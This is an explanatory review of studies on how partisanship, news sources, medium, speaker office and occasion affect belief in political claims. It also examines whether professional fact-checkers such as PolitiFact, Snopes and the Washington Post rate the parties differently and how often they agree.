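Woon also found that personal reputation mattered. In the third wave, liking a politician was about three times as strongly linked to believing their claims when participants could see the name. Participants' verdicts depended less on whether a claim was true when it came from one of the four most divisive speakers (Trump, Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders), especially among supporters of the other party. Woon concluded that strong feelings about such figures can outweigh the truth in people's judgements.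 But the same pattern appeared among opponents who saw no name, and participants were no better at recognising these four speakers than the others. The effect may have come partly from the claims themselves, for example if they were harder to judge.

### When only the party label changes

Invented politicians have no reputation, so they allow a cleaner test of party. Reins and Wiegmann, in *Actual and Perceived Partisan Bias in Judgments of Political Misinformation as Lies*, wrote six short stories in which a fictional representative deceives an interviewer about a neutral subject such as unemployment or taxes. Some participants read that the representative was a Democrat, and others read that the representative was a Republican. In half of the versions the politician stated a falsehood, and in the rest the politician said something literally true that implied one. Bill Clinton did the latter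 when he said of Monica Lewinsky, "There is not a sexual relationship", after the relationship had ended.

The 1,040 participants were slightly more willing to say that a politician had lied if the politician was from the other party. In the first experiment, with 400 people, this difference was statistically reliable only for misleading implications. In the second, with 640, it was reliable for both kinds of deception but still small. Participants generally agreed that deceivers from their own party had also lied.

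Participants expected much more bias from other people. Researchers often measure differences in standard deviations, the typical spread of people's answers, and by convention call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. For misleading implications, Democrats predicted that Republicans' ratings of Democratic and Republican deceivers would differ by 2.4 standard deviations, and Republicans predicted a difference of 1.6 among Democrats. Participants even expected medium to large differences, between 0.6 and 1.3, from members of their own party. The method may have inflated these predictions, because each person judged the same stories for themselves, as they thought Democrats would and as they thought Republicans would, which invites people to draw a contrast. Still, a reader who attributes every partisan disagreement about lying to bias is probably overestimating bias.

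Calling something a lie is also easier than checking a claim. The stories presented the claims as false, so participants had evidence that readers usually lack. A party label should matter least in that situation. Reins and Wiegmann add that the results might have been different if the claims had been about abortion or immigration, or if people had felt attached to the politician.

People can recognise a falsehood without objecting to it. In research described by Carnegie Mellon University, partisans were most forgiving of their own politicians' falsehoods when these served the party's policy agenda, for example on gun control, and less forgiving when politicians lied about their own lives. Partisans took a policy falsehood as a sign that their side could trust the politician, even though it damaged the politician's general trustworthiness. Some apparent belief in a co-partisan's claims may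 therefore be tolerance of claims that people recognise as false.

More recent experiments with party labels have measured things other than judgements of truth. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* varied the party of a messenger who described cooling the earth by reflecting sunlight. On a scale from 0 to 10, Republicans' trust in the messenger was 1.03 points higher when the messenger was a Republican, and Democrats' trust was 1.26 points higher when the messenger was a Democrat. Support for the technology rose by only about 0.4 points in each party, so people evidently did not accept the message to the same degree that they trusted the messenger more. *A political spectrograph* describes a survey in which only some participants saw the words "A Democrat says" or "A Republican says" before each statement. The label hardly changed where they placed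 the statement on the political spectrum, perhaps because, as with Woon's claims, they could already tell from the wording.

### Does a news outlet have the same effect?

People often read a politician's claim in a report by CNN or Fox News, and the outlet is a separate cue from the politician's party. An outlet vouches for many people's statements and has its own reputation for checking them, so trust in Fox News may not work the same way as trust in a Republican senator.

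In July 2017, Clayton, Davis and colleagues showed 3,932 people on Mechanical Turk a short article about the Republican health care bills then before Congress (*Partisan motivated reasoning and misinformation in the media*, 2019). The article had a CNN header, a Fox News header or no header. One version correctly reported that young adults could stay on their parents' insurance until 26, and the other falsely reported that they would lose it at 18. Participants then rated the false statement on a four-point scale.

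Reading the false version had by far the largest effect on whether people believed the statement, whatever their party. The outlet made little difference. The false version was slightly less persuasive to Democrats under the Fox News header, by 0.20 points, but the header's effect on them did not differ reliably from its effect on Republicans. Clayton and colleagues took the results as a warning that people tend to believe what they read, but they also mention that some participants may have treated the question as a test of whether they had read the article. The design also limited the effect partisanship could have, since it used a single article about a provision popular with both parties.

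In *Source Information Affects Interpretations of the News across Multiple Age Groups* (2021), researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette and the University of Waikato describe an experiment in which 376 students and 205 Mechanical Turk workers rated how real or fake 50 headlines seemed on a five-point scale. The researchers randomly attributed the headlines to the New York Times, Fox News, the right-wing site Breitbart, the left-wing site Occupy Democrats or no source. Democrats rated New York Times headlines 0.18 points more real than Republicans did, and Occupy Democrats headlines 0.15 points more real. Those differences were only slightly larger than the 0.12-point gap for headlines with no source, which was not statistically reliable. There was no appreciable gap for Fox News or Breitbart headlines.

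The researchers ran a second experiment with 201 people, using headlines from CNN and Fox News. They chose these outlets because an earlier survey had found that Democrats and Republicans differed most in how much they trusted them. Democrats rated Fox News headlines 0.26 points less real than Republicans did. But they rated CNN headlines 0.25 points less real than people with no party or another party did, the opposite of what party loyalty would predict. These estimates are rough because the sample included only 44 Republicans.

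Naming the outlet also made little difference in a larger body of research. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), compared studies that showed the source of a news item with studies that did not. It found no reliable difference in how well people told true news from false or in how sceptical they were overall. The political slant of the news mattered more. In 31 samples, people told true from false about equally well whether or not the news suited their side, but their scepticism differed. None of these studies tested the same claims under both a speaker's name and an outlet's, so they cannot show that speakers matter more than outlets, although the effect of Trump's name points that way.

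### Why do people believe their own side more?

Psychologists offer several explanations for why a speaker's party affects belief. People may use party as a mental shortcut, or source heuristic. They may trust one side more because they have seen it prove right more often, or think they have. Or they may be engaging in motivated reasoning, judging claims in a way that protects their loyalty to a party. The first two explanations are compatible, because people probably learn the shortcut from experience. Under either one, people should change their minds about a source when they get good evidence of its accuracy, whereas people protecting a loyalty should resist that evidence, or at least accept it more slowly, when it favours the other party.

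In the feedback experiments that researchers in Maastricht reported in *Facts Over Partisanship*, participants changed their minds, and their learning did not differ between political and neutral messages. *Motivated reasoning or biased prior impressions*, an earlier version of the research, reports that the speed of learning depended on the strength of the evidence about a source, not on the source's party. This is hard to explain if people were defending their side. However, participants who particularly disliked the other party had a stronger initial preference for sources from their own. Their dislike could have produced this stronger preference directly, or they could have spent years hearing about the other party's mistakes.

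Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, found a similar pattern with non-political headlines. Democrats showed partisan bias by giving too little weight to accurate advice from Republicans, and they wrongly believed that fellow Democrats were better at the task. Republicans made this mistake much less. When feedback suggested that the other party's members were competent, participants changed their estimates substantially in those members' favour.

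*The Bias-and-Expertise Model* reports that political sources were more persuasive when their claims conflicted with their own leaning. People seem to consider what a speaker has to gain, as well as whether the speaker is on their side. The slight advantage of Republican corrections in the second Trump experiment fits this explanation, although Swire and colleagues advise caution because the effect was so small.

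Partisan gaps can also arise because people have heard different things. The Louisiana researchers showed people a video of a 2018 clash at the White House between the CNN reporter Jim Acosta and an intern who was trying to take his microphone. Republicans judged Acosta more harshly than Democrats did, but the difference was statistically reliable only among people who already knew of the incident. Republicans and Democrats in that group had probably learned of it from different outlets. The gap among the others fell just short of statistical reliability, so they may have differed by party too.

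Motivation still plays some part, as the experiment with Team Spain and Team Greece, reported by the Association for Psychological Science, showed. *Evidence resistance in polarized information environments*, based on 735 people who judged political headlines, argues that political motives also distort judgements of which outlets are reliable, contrary to the Maastricht results. The type of claim may explain part of the disagreement. Unlike Zhang and Rand's headlines, which flattered neither side, the statements about Spain and Greece flattered one team or the other. People probably trust speakers from their own party mainly because they are mistaken about who is reliable, and wishful thinking probably has more effect when the claim itself is good news for their side.

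Participants in the studies by Swire, Woon, and Reins and Wiegmann all came from the United States, where party and political values are closely linked. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* points out that researchers in such a two-party system can hardly tell whether people are protecting their group or defending their values. In countries with many parties, people with similar values often vote differently, so an experiment could attribute a claim to a politician from a rival party who shares the participant's values. The result would bear directly on Regina Rini's argument for trusting members of one's own party, which depends on party being a sign of shared values.

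### Do people believe the answers they give?

Survey participants face no penalty for a wrong answer, so they may answer to support their party rather than to report what they believe. For example, a Republican who knows that unemployment fell under a Democratic president may prefer not to say so. Researchers test for this by paying people for correct answers, which should close the gap between the parties if it is insincere. PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020) describes one such study, by Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar, on facts in dispute at the time. According to the headline, insincerity does not fully explain the gap.

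Earlier studies of this kind mostly used facts that had already been in the news. Some participants may have known the right answer and needed only a reason to give it. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, wrote 20 statements from little-known findings in social science, reversing half of them to make them false. Each suited either liberals or conservatives. In the first of three studies, 350 people received either a flat fee or a fee plus ten cents for each correct verdict, minus ten cents for each wrong one. They judged the following shares of statements to be true:

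| Statement | Flat fee | Paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True, suits the participant's side | 68.1% | 65.8% |
| True, suits the other side | 40.0% | 46.5% |
| False, suits the participant's side | 52.1% | 41.8% |
| False, suits the other side | 26.2% | 25.2% |

When paid a flat fee, people accepted statements that suited their side about 27 percentage points more often than statements that did not. Paying them for accuracy cut this gap to about 18 points. It also improved their discernment between true and false statements from roughly 15 points to 23, by almost the same amount for both sides' statements. Some of the original gap therefore came from careless or insincere answers, but about two-thirds of it remained.

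Because ten cents is a small incentive, the second study offered 402 people $1.50 for each correct verdict and deducted the same amount for each error. This time 78 percent of the gap remained, and the remaining bias cost participants an average of $7.20 each. In the third study, 592 people could avoid any risk of losing money by rating a statement false. If they had relied on politics only when unsure, many should have chosen that option when the penalty for wrongly calling a statement true was large. The bias persisted, so Stein and colleagues concluded that many participants were confident in their mistakes. Some may have answered as they thought social scientists would, in which case their private beliefs could have been even further apart.

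None of these statements had a named speaker, so the results show that people sincerely believe claims that suit their side, but not that they sincerely trust its politicians. Zhang and Rand came closer to testing that trust. When they paid participants more for correctly estimating which party's members were better at judging headlines, the estimates stayed the same. Payment for accuracy also made no difference in the Maastricht experiments, where participants learned which sources to trust just as well without it.

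## Do the speaker's office and the setting change whether people believe a claim?

A setting consists of an *occasion* and a *medium*, and either can change without the other. Nancy Pelosi could have given her "Meet the Press" interview on the radio, or made the same promise on television from the stage of a party convention. Her *office* as leader of the House Democrats would have been the same either way.

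### Why might these cues carry information?

The setting is evidence about whether a claim is true if speakers tell the truth more often there, or if false claims are more likely to be challenged. At a convention, almost nobody in the hall wants to correct the speaker, so exaggerating carries little risk. But the speech is scripted, and staff have had time to check the figures or find wording that misleads without being false. In a debate, the speaker has to improvise, which makes mistakes more likely, but the opponent gains by exposing them. It isn't obvious whether conventions or debates should produce more true claims.

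An interviewer's silence can also be evidence that a claim is true. Suppose, with invented figures, that a well-prepared interviewer challenges 60 percent of a guest's false claims and 10 percent of the true ones. True claims then go unchallenged 90 percent of the time and false ones 40 percent, so silence has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. A viewer who thought the claim equally likely to be true or false should now think it about 69 percent likely to be true. If the interviewer challenges only 5 percent of false claims and 1 percent of true ones, silence is very weak evidence, and the same viewer should think the claim only about 51 percent likely to be true.

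According to *Politician Seeking Voter* (Boukes and Boomgaarden, 2016), interviewers on current affairs programmes interrupt, repeat questions and press politicians to account for their actions. Hosts of entertainment talk shows tend to be friendly, let their guests speak at length, and commonly agree beforehand which topics to avoid. A reader who sees only "in an interview" under a quotation cannot tell which kind of interview it was, or whether anyone objected.

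A recording of a politician saying that premiums will fall is evidence that the politician said it, and the voice or face may give some hint of whether the politician believes it. The medium has little bearing on whether premiums will fall, since a politician can sincerely say something false on camera.

A speaker's office can affect whether people believe a claim, because it can affect what the speaker knows, their motives and what they risk if caught in a falsehood. A budget director sees figures that a county commissioner does not, and risks more by misquoting them. Both reasons apply best to subjects the office deals with, so they give the budget director no special authority on vaccines. People in high office can also have more to defend, which may give them a motive to mislead.

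### Does it matter whether people read, hear or see a claim?

The psychologist Richard Wiseman asked the British public to spot a lie on television, on the radio or in a newspaper, and reported the result in *Nature* in 1995. Sir Robin Day, a broadcaster famous for questioning politicians, gave two interviews about his favourite film. He lied in the first, naming *Gone With the Wind*, and told the truth in the second, naming *Some Like It Hot*. Someone guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Watts's *Politicians lie better on television* reports that 52 percent of the television viewers who rang in picked out the lie, compared with 64 percent of Daily Telegraph readers and 73 percent of Radio 1 listeners.

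About 87,000 viewers of the BBC science programme "Tomorrow's World" called, but the large sample does not make up for the weak design. People chose whether to take part, and readers of a conservative newspaper differ from listeners to a pop station in age and much else. The test also used only one pair of interviews, so anyone who picked the first for some other reason counted as having detected the lie. Wiseman (1996), in *'MegaLab UK'*, presents the test as a demonstration that involved the public in science, and it is best read that way. Despite the headline, Day was not a politician, and a fact-checker could not have verified his claim about his favourite film.

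Randomized experiments give firmer evidence on a different question, whether a politician said the words at all. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, showed people real speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden alongside fabricated ones. (A deepfake is a recording that software has altered or generated to make someone appear to say something they did not.) In the first experiment 501 people judged 32 speeches, half of them fake, and learned after each answer whether they were right. For a later experiment with 1,006 people, the researchers improved the fakes, used computer-generated voices in place of actors, and gave no feedback until the end. Participants judged the following shares of speeches correctly:

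| What participants received | First experiment | Later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 62% |
| Audio | 81% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% |

People who had only the words to go on did little better than guess. Sound helped a great deal in the first experiment and much less in the later one. The loss of feedback may explain some of that difference, but the voices mattered too. In a separate test of the improved videos, people caught 83 percent of the fakes voiced by actors and 72 percent of those with computer-generated voices. These fakes were made with 2023 software, so the advantage of video over text may be smaller now.

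Seeing a speaker can also make people more likely to believe that a voice is real. Groh and colleagues took genuine footage of the two presidents and sometimes replaced the sound with an actor reading the same words. The 206 participants correctly judged whether the voice was the president's or an actor's 80 percent of the time, with or without the picture. But they answered "actor" for 55 percent of the clips they only heard and 45 percent of those they also saw, which shows that the picture created a response bias towards believing the voice was real.

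Outside an experiment, hardly anyone looks for fakes. When the researchers asked 200 people only what came to mind, participants voiced suspicion about 32 percent of fake videos with sound, 13 percent of fake audio clips and 7 percent of fake transcripts. They also voiced suspicion about 5 percent of genuine transcripts, so readers were only slightly more suspicious of invented quotations than of real ones.

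People can believe that a politician made a claim without believing the claim itself. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, measured something close to both beliefs. They showed 7,609 Americans messages drawn from 72 clips, 48 from political advertisements and 24 from widely watched videos about COVID-19. For each message, participants watched the clip, read a transcript that also described the images, or received nothing. After a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders, for instance, the researchers asked whether he had said that public colleges should be free, and whether participants agreed that they should be.

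Compared with the transcript, video raised belief that the event had happened by 0.26 standard deviations for the advertisements and 0.28 for the COVID-19 clips. It raised agreement by only 0.08 and 0.11. The transcript raised agreement by 0.07 and 0.14 compared with nothing, about as much as the sound and pictures added. Video's largest effect on agreement for any clip was smaller than its smallest effect on belief that the event had happened. The advantage of video did not vary consistently with participants' party.

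Agreeing with Sanders about college fees is different from judging whether a checkable claim is true. In experiments that use checkable claims, someone who rejects a printed sentence attributed to Pelosi may doubt the sentence or doubt that Pelosi said it. Researchers who change only the name attached to the sentence cannot tell which unless they ask about both.

An older experiment, Wiegman's *Communication modality and attitude change in a realistic experiment* (1989), presented an interview with the leader of the Socialists in the Dutch parliament on television, on the radio or as a newspaper article. The interview changed people's attitudes, but the amount of change did not differ reliably between the three media, among either Socialists or other voters. This result is compatible with Wittenberg and colleagues' finding, because an effect as small as theirs would be easy to miss without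 thousands of participants.

A well-known story about the first debate between John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon, in 1960, suggests a much larger effect. Television viewers supposedly thought Kennedy had won, while radio listeners preferred Nixon. But people had chosen whether to watch or listen, so the two audiences may already have differed in politics. In *The Power of Television Images* (2003), James Druckman tested the story with an experiment in which some participants watched the debate and others only listened to it. Seeing the candidates did affect how people judged the debate, and viewers relied more than listeners on their impressions of the candidates' personalities. Because participants judged the two men over a whole debate, we can't tell from the results whether seeing Kennedy made any one of his claims more believable.

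*Crowd-O-Meter* (Sameki, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) came closer, because it used claims that PolitiFact had rated. The researchers chose 20 statements from the 2016 presidential campaign, ten by Trump and ten by Hillary Clinton. One group of paid workers read the statements with the candidate's name attached, and another watched clips of the candidates making them. The researchers then identified workers whose ratings of a candidate's statements were consistently higher or lower than PolitiFact's, and trained a program to predict which workers these would be.

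Versions of the program that used only what workers reported about themselves, including their party, choice of candidate and use of news, were more accurate after video than after text. Accuracy rose from 66 to 80 percent for Trump's claims and from 57 to 77 percent for Clinton's. Results were mixed for versions that used only behaviour, such as how long workers took to answer. Sameki and colleagues suggest that people react more strongly when they see a candidate's appearance and gestures, which would fit a larger partisan effect for video than for text. However, the researchers measured only how well the program predicted workers' leanings, and a leaning can become easier to predict without becoming larger. They did not measure how far video moved the ratings or test whether it made claims more believable overall.

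### Does the speaker's office matter?

Woon's experiment could not separate the effect of office from the effects of name and party. In *Effects of Media, Communicator, and Message Position on Attitude Change*, Andreoli and Worchel (1978) varied who delivered a message (a newscaster, a former representative, a sitting representative or a candidate) and whether it was delivered on television, on the radio or in writing. Participants trusted the newscaster and the former representative most, the sitting representative less and the candidate least.

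Participants seem to have considered what the speaker stood to gain, since a candidate needs votes and a former representative no longer does. If they had been judging by rank or access to information, they should have believed the sitting representative at least as much as the former one.

The effect of the medium also depended on the speaker's role. Television was the most effective for the newscaster and the former representative, but the least effective for the candidate. Averaged over all the speakers, the medium made no difference. Wiegman's result suggests that television does not put every politician at a disadvantage, because it was no less effective than radio or print for a well-known party leader in office.

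*Is That Source Credible?*, a doctoral dissertation, describes two experiments that varied a source's expertise and party at the same time. It reports that participants took expertise into account even when party favoured the opposite judgement. This supports Millar's view that people can recognise competence on the other side. However, expertise is not the same as office, since a senator may know little about vaccines and a former health official who holds no office may know a great deal.

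Neither work compares two ranks of politician from the same party. A direct test would attribute the same two claims to an invented Democrat, described to some participants as a senator and to others as a town councillor. One claim would be about the speaker's official business and the other about something else. If people treat office as a sign of knowledge, the title of senator should raise belief in the first claim more than in the second.

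### Does the occasion matter?

Boukes and Boomgaarden randomly assigned Dutch adults to watch a politician on an entertainment talk show, the same politician on a current affairs programme, or neither. The talk show raised trust in politicians among viewers who knew little about politics and lowered it among those who knew the most. They had expected this split, reasoning that knowledgeable viewers can better resist a flattering portrait and may see the appearance as a campaign tactic.

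This experiment shows that the type of interview can affect an audience, but the researchers did not keep the politician's words the same. The two programmes differed in topic and tone as well as in how hard the interviewer pressed the politician. The researchers measured trust in politicians generally, and a viewer may come to like politicians more without believing any particular statistic.

None of these experiments told some participants that a checkable sentence came from a convention speech and others that the same sentence came from a radio interview, so they give no direct evidence on the effect of occasion. Such an experiment would be easy to run with written claims, keeping the speaker and medium the same and adding a group who were told no occasion. Pelosi's sentence would be a poor choice, because people may take "everybody" less literally at a convention. A claim such as "unemployment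 fell by one point last year" would be better because people are less likely to interpret it differently depending on the occasion.

### Do fact-checkers' verdicts differ by venue?

RJI averaged PolitiFact's ratings up to February 2017 for 538 people and organisations that the site had checked at least four times. A rating of True counted as 1, False as 0 and Pants on Fire as −0.10, with the other ratings spaced evenly between True and False. Some of the averages look like a ranking of venues:

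| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Print journalists | 0.63 |
| Politicians | 0.48 |
| Talk radio | 0.19 |
| Social media | 0.13 |
| Chain e-mails (one part of social media) | 0.03 |

These groups mostly classify speakers by role rather than by where they spoke. The analysis assigned each person to the role in which they had made most of their checked statements. "Talk radio" therefore means hosts such as Rush Limbaugh, and a senator's remark on Limbaugh's programme would count towards the politicians' average. The data treat "chain email" as a speaker, with 178 ratings, because no named person could be held responsible for the claims. Its low score may partly reflect anonymity, since anonymous claims have nobody to defend them.

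The scores also depend on which claims the editors picked. Suppose, again with invented figures, that interviews and chain e-mails each contain 800 true claims and 200 false ones. Editors check 40 true and 20 false claims from the interviews because the speakers are important. They check 8 true and 32 false claims from the e-mails because only the startling messages attract attention. In the published verdicts, 67 percent of the interview claims would be true and 20 percent of the e-mail claims, although the two sources were equally accurate. Chain e-mails may well be less accurate than interviews, but one cannot tell by how much from a tally of verdicts, and a classifier that uses the venue as an input learns from the same tally.

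## Do professional fact-checkers treat the parties differently?

American fact-checkers rate Republican claims false more often than Democratic ones. In the PolitiFact ratings that RJI averaged in 2017, where True counts as 1 and False as 0, the 208 Democrats scored 0.52 on average and the 224 Republicans 0.43. The gap is about a third of one step on PolitiFact's scale. Donald Trump's score of 0.23 does not explain the gap, because RJI averaged across people, not claims, and leaving him out would raise the Republican average by only about 0.001. *Politifact Language Audit* (Card, Lin and Smith, 2018) counted about 10,000 articles instead and found the same pattern. Democrats were overrepresented in all three ratings at the true end of the scale, and Republicans in all three at the false end.

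The counts are easy to reproduce, and the argument is about their cause. Republican politicians may make more false claims. Fact-checkers may pick out false claims more eagerly when a Republican makes them. Or they may hold Republicans to a stricter standard once they have picked a claim. Suppose that 60 percent of the published verdicts on Democrats are "true" and 45 percent of those on Republicans. With invented figures, each explanation can produce exactly that result:

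| Explanation | Democrats' claims that are true | Republicans' claims that are true | What the checkers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 45% | Choose claims at random and rate them correctly |
| Selection | 60% | 60% | Rate correctly, but are nearly twice as likely to choose a false Republican claim as a true one |
| Standards | 60% | 60% | Choose at random, but rate a quarter of the true Republican claims false |

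Published verdicts alone are not enough to tell whether the parties differ in accuracy, whether fact-checkers are biased in which claims they select, or whether they apply different standards to each party. To compare the parties' accuracy, researchers would need a random sample of everything politicians claim. They could detect selection bias by comparing that sample with the claims fact-checkers chose. To test for different standards, they would need to have professional fact-checkers rate the same claims attributed to speakers from different parties, or rate claims without knowing who made them.

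### How much could selection explain?

By 2017, PolitiFact had checked Republicans' statements 43 percent more often than Democrats'. RJI attributed this largely to the site's most active local partners, which were in Republican-leaning states such as Texas and Florida. Checking a party more often lowers its average rating only if the extra claims are worse than the rest. Choosing claims because they sound wrong does lower the average. Journalists who mostly disagree with Republicans might think more Republican statements sound wrong, even if they don't intend to be unfair.

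The choice of which claims to check can change the figures a lot. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, found that 28.65 percent of fact-checks at Snopes, a site known for investigating internet rumours, rated the claim True or Mostly True, compared with 10.95 percent at PolitiFact. The two sites focus on different kinds of claims and use somewhat different rating scales, and neither figure measures how much of what Americans hear is true. Fact-checkers also leave most claims unchecked. The Reporters' Lab, a research centre at Duke University, counted more than 1,300 claims that local American fact-checkers examined in 2022 up to Election Day, and thousands more that they did not.

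The Washington Post Fact Checker came closest to removing selection by trying to log every false or misleading claim Trump made as president. Its database reached 30,573 claims. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) reports that the same team used the same procedure for the first 100 days of Trump and of Joe Biden, and checked substantially more statements by Trump. That is some evidence of a real difference in accuracy between the two men, but it is a count, not a rate, so Trump's total also depends on how much he talked. The Post also used its own standards to decide what counted as misleading, and a comparison of two presidents can't be generalized to their parties.

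### Whom do false claims mention?

In *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) collected 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes had checked between January 2008 and July 2023. They searched the statements for the names of 3,703 Republican and Democratic politicians and found at least one in just over a quarter of them. They compared statements rated true with statements rated false, counting Half True as false.

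Among statements checked right at an election, the odds of mentioning mainly Democrats were 88.1 percent higher for false statements than for true ones, while the odds of mentioning mainly Republicans were 26.5 percent lower. The model lets these differences vary with the time left until the next election. A year before an election, its coefficients imply odds about 79 percent higher for Democrats and only about 9 percent lower for Republicans, so the finding about Democrats is much more robust.

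These results are easy to misread because they concern the politicians a statement names, not the politician who made it. For example, the false claim that John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, rigged the polls counts as a false statement mentioning a Democrat, although it attacks him. Chuai and colleagues suspected that many of the false statements were attacks of this kind. They looked for words expressing contempt, anger or disgust, and treated a statement as pro-Republican if it used them while mainly naming Democrats. By this measure, false statements leaned slightly towards the Republicans and true ones slightly towards the Democrats. The measure is crude because the presence of angry words doesn't show whom the anger is aimed at.

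The pattern held when Chuai and colleagues controlled for whether the speaker was a Democrat, a Republican or neither, so the familiar party gap does not fully explain it. But they say it could come from biased selection or from one side producing more misinformation, and that separating the two would probably require a representative sample of all the misinformation in circulation.

They do cite earlier research in which widely shared political falsehoods more often favoured Republicans, which supports the second explanation. But one of those studies also appears in their list of research that depends on fact-checkers' assessments. Such a study cannot show that the fact-checkers are unbiased, because any bias in their verdicts would carry over into its results.

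### Does PolitiFact write about the parties differently?

A checker who held Republicans to a stricter standard might also write about them in a different tone. Card and colleagues looked for such differences in PolitiFact's articles, with funding from the Knight Foundation and in cooperation with PolitiFact. They removed all quotations and trained a program to guess each speaker's party from PolitiFact's own words.

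The program was right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for always guessing "Republican". But it relied mostly on obvious clues such as party names, politicians' names and the ratings themselves, and without those words its accuracy fell to 65 percent. Among the remaining words, "claim", "however" and "actually" were associated with Republicans, while "source", "reported" and "statistics" were associated with Democrats. Card and colleagues thought this might follow from the ratings, because an article that rates a statement False needs more words of contradiction.

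Other tests found little evidence of bias. Articles about the two parties contained similar proportions of positive and negative words and similar numbers of hedges such as "may" and "likely". A model that matched phrases to political ideologies found slightly more right-leaning than left-leaning language, whichever party the speaker belonged to. Articles about guns resembled news stories that favoured gun control, but at least partly because the program used to compare them treated ordinary words such as "gun" as signs of that position. PolitiFact almost never used the phrase "illegal aliens", which a reader who prefers that phrase might see as liberal bias.

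Card and colleagues detected no systematic difference in treatment, but said their analysis could not determine whether PolitiFact's verdicts or choice of claims were biased. An editor can write an even-tempered article about a Republican and still rate the claim False when a Democrat would have received Mostly False. The researchers recommended that experts compare the kinds and amounts of evidence in articles about each party, which would come closer to testing whether both are held to the same standards.

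### How often do fact-checkers agree?

If PolitiFact's editors had a bias of their own, other organisations should reach different verdicts on the same claims. Researchers have compared their verdicts several times, and the results at first seem to conflict.

The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* found 95 to 100 percent agreement among PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the Washington Post Fact Checker on campaign advertisements. It covers 53 claims from 2008 and 97 from 2012 that at least two of the three had examined. Lee and colleagues describe other studies that found more disagreement. Morgan Marietta and co-authors compared the same three organisations on broader disputes. All three agreed that climate change exists, but they differed over the consequences of the national debt, and only PolitiFact had assessed the influence of racism.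 Chloe Lim compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post on statements by the 2016 presidential candidates. Only 10 percent of the statements had been checked by both. The two agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods, but less often on claims in the middle of the scale.

Lee and colleagues worked on a larger scale. They used a program to match claims that Snopes and PolitiFact had both checked between 2016 and August 2022, and found matches for 749 of Snopes's 11,639. The two sites gave the same rating to 521 of them, or 69.6 percent. The researchers then read the other 228 pairs to see what had gone wrong:

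| Reason for the different ratings | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra categories, such as "satire" | 98 |
| The sites focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| One site checked before the evidence was in | 13 |
| A real contradiction | 1 |

The single contradiction between Snopes and PolitiFact depended on the meaning of "anyone", much as the verdict on Nancy Pelosi's health care claim depended on "everybody". Ben Carson, later a member of Trump's cabinet, wrote in 2014 that anyone caught in voter fraud should be deported and stripped of citizenship. Both sites checked the claim that he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True, while PolitiFact thought it could mean any American and rated the claim Mostly False.

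The figure of one contradiction in 749 depends on a generous definition of agreement. The 59 pairs with a different focus include a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21 percent pay rise. Snopes rated it False because salaries had not changed, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. Neither site made a mistake, but a checker's sympathies could influence which of these facts to focus on. Lee and colleagues also read only the pairs whose ratings differed, so they would have counted two different claims as agreement if the ratings happened to match. The sites are also not fully independent. PolitiFact cited Snopes's earlier check when it rated False a claim that the rapper DMX had been vaccinated days before his heart attack.

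Markowitz and colleagues also found that fact-checkers tended to agree that statements were false but disagree about how false they were. They took 513 statements by President Trump that PolitiFact had rated Half True or lower, and found 77.4 percent of them in the Washington Post's database. For 109 statements, they could compare PolitiFact's rating with the Post's, which runs from one to four "Pinocchios". The correlation was 0.45, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Most differences were of one category, but a few were larger. The Post gave four Pinocchios to Trump's boast that he had won awards for environmental protection, while PolitiFact rated it Half True because he had once received an award for donating land.

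Markowitz and colleagues report almost complete agreement between fact-checkers on whether a statement was true or false, but their design made disagreement hard to see. The Post's database contained no statements that the Post had found true, so a statement that PolitiFact rated False and the Post found accurate would have looked like one the Post had never checked. The reverse comparison is more informative. Of 64 statements that PolitiFact rated True or Mostly True, only one appeared in the Post's database of falsehoods. In a further sample of 100 PolitiFact checks, Snopes had also examined 8 of the statements and FactCheck.org had examined 21, with no disagreement about which were true.

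These studies make it unlikely that PolitiFact regularly calls true Republican claims false while its competitors rate them correctly, but they cannot rule out a smaller bias. If editors rated a little over a third of Republican claims one step lower than the same claims from Democrats, that would account for the whole gap in RJI's scores. One-step differences between organisations are common, and none of these studies tested whether they occur more often for one party's claims.

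### Could fact-checkers share a bias?

Comparing fact-checkers' ratings can expose an error that only one organisation makes, but not one that they all make. If two organisations both mark Republicans down by one step, their ratings can still agree perfectly. Fact-checkers have similar training, read the same newspapers and consult many of the same experts, so a shared bias is plausible.

The political scientist Joseph Uscinski made this argument during an exchange about whether fact-checking is possible. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) had objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as if it were one, and that they rate predictions about events that have not happened. They thought both practices assume that facts are never open to interpretation, which leaves no room for genuine political disagreement about them. Both objections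 apply to PolitiFact's rating of Pelosi's sentence, because it gave a single rating to a prediction containing three promises.

Michelle Amazeen, a communication researcher, replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that Uscinski and Butler had taken some of their examples from outlets that do not check facts regularly or consistently, and so had made the same selection error they accused fact-checkers of making. She also took agreement between fact-checkers as a sign of their accuracy. Uscinski answered in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)* (2015) that shared political bias could explain the agreement just as easily as shared access to the truth.

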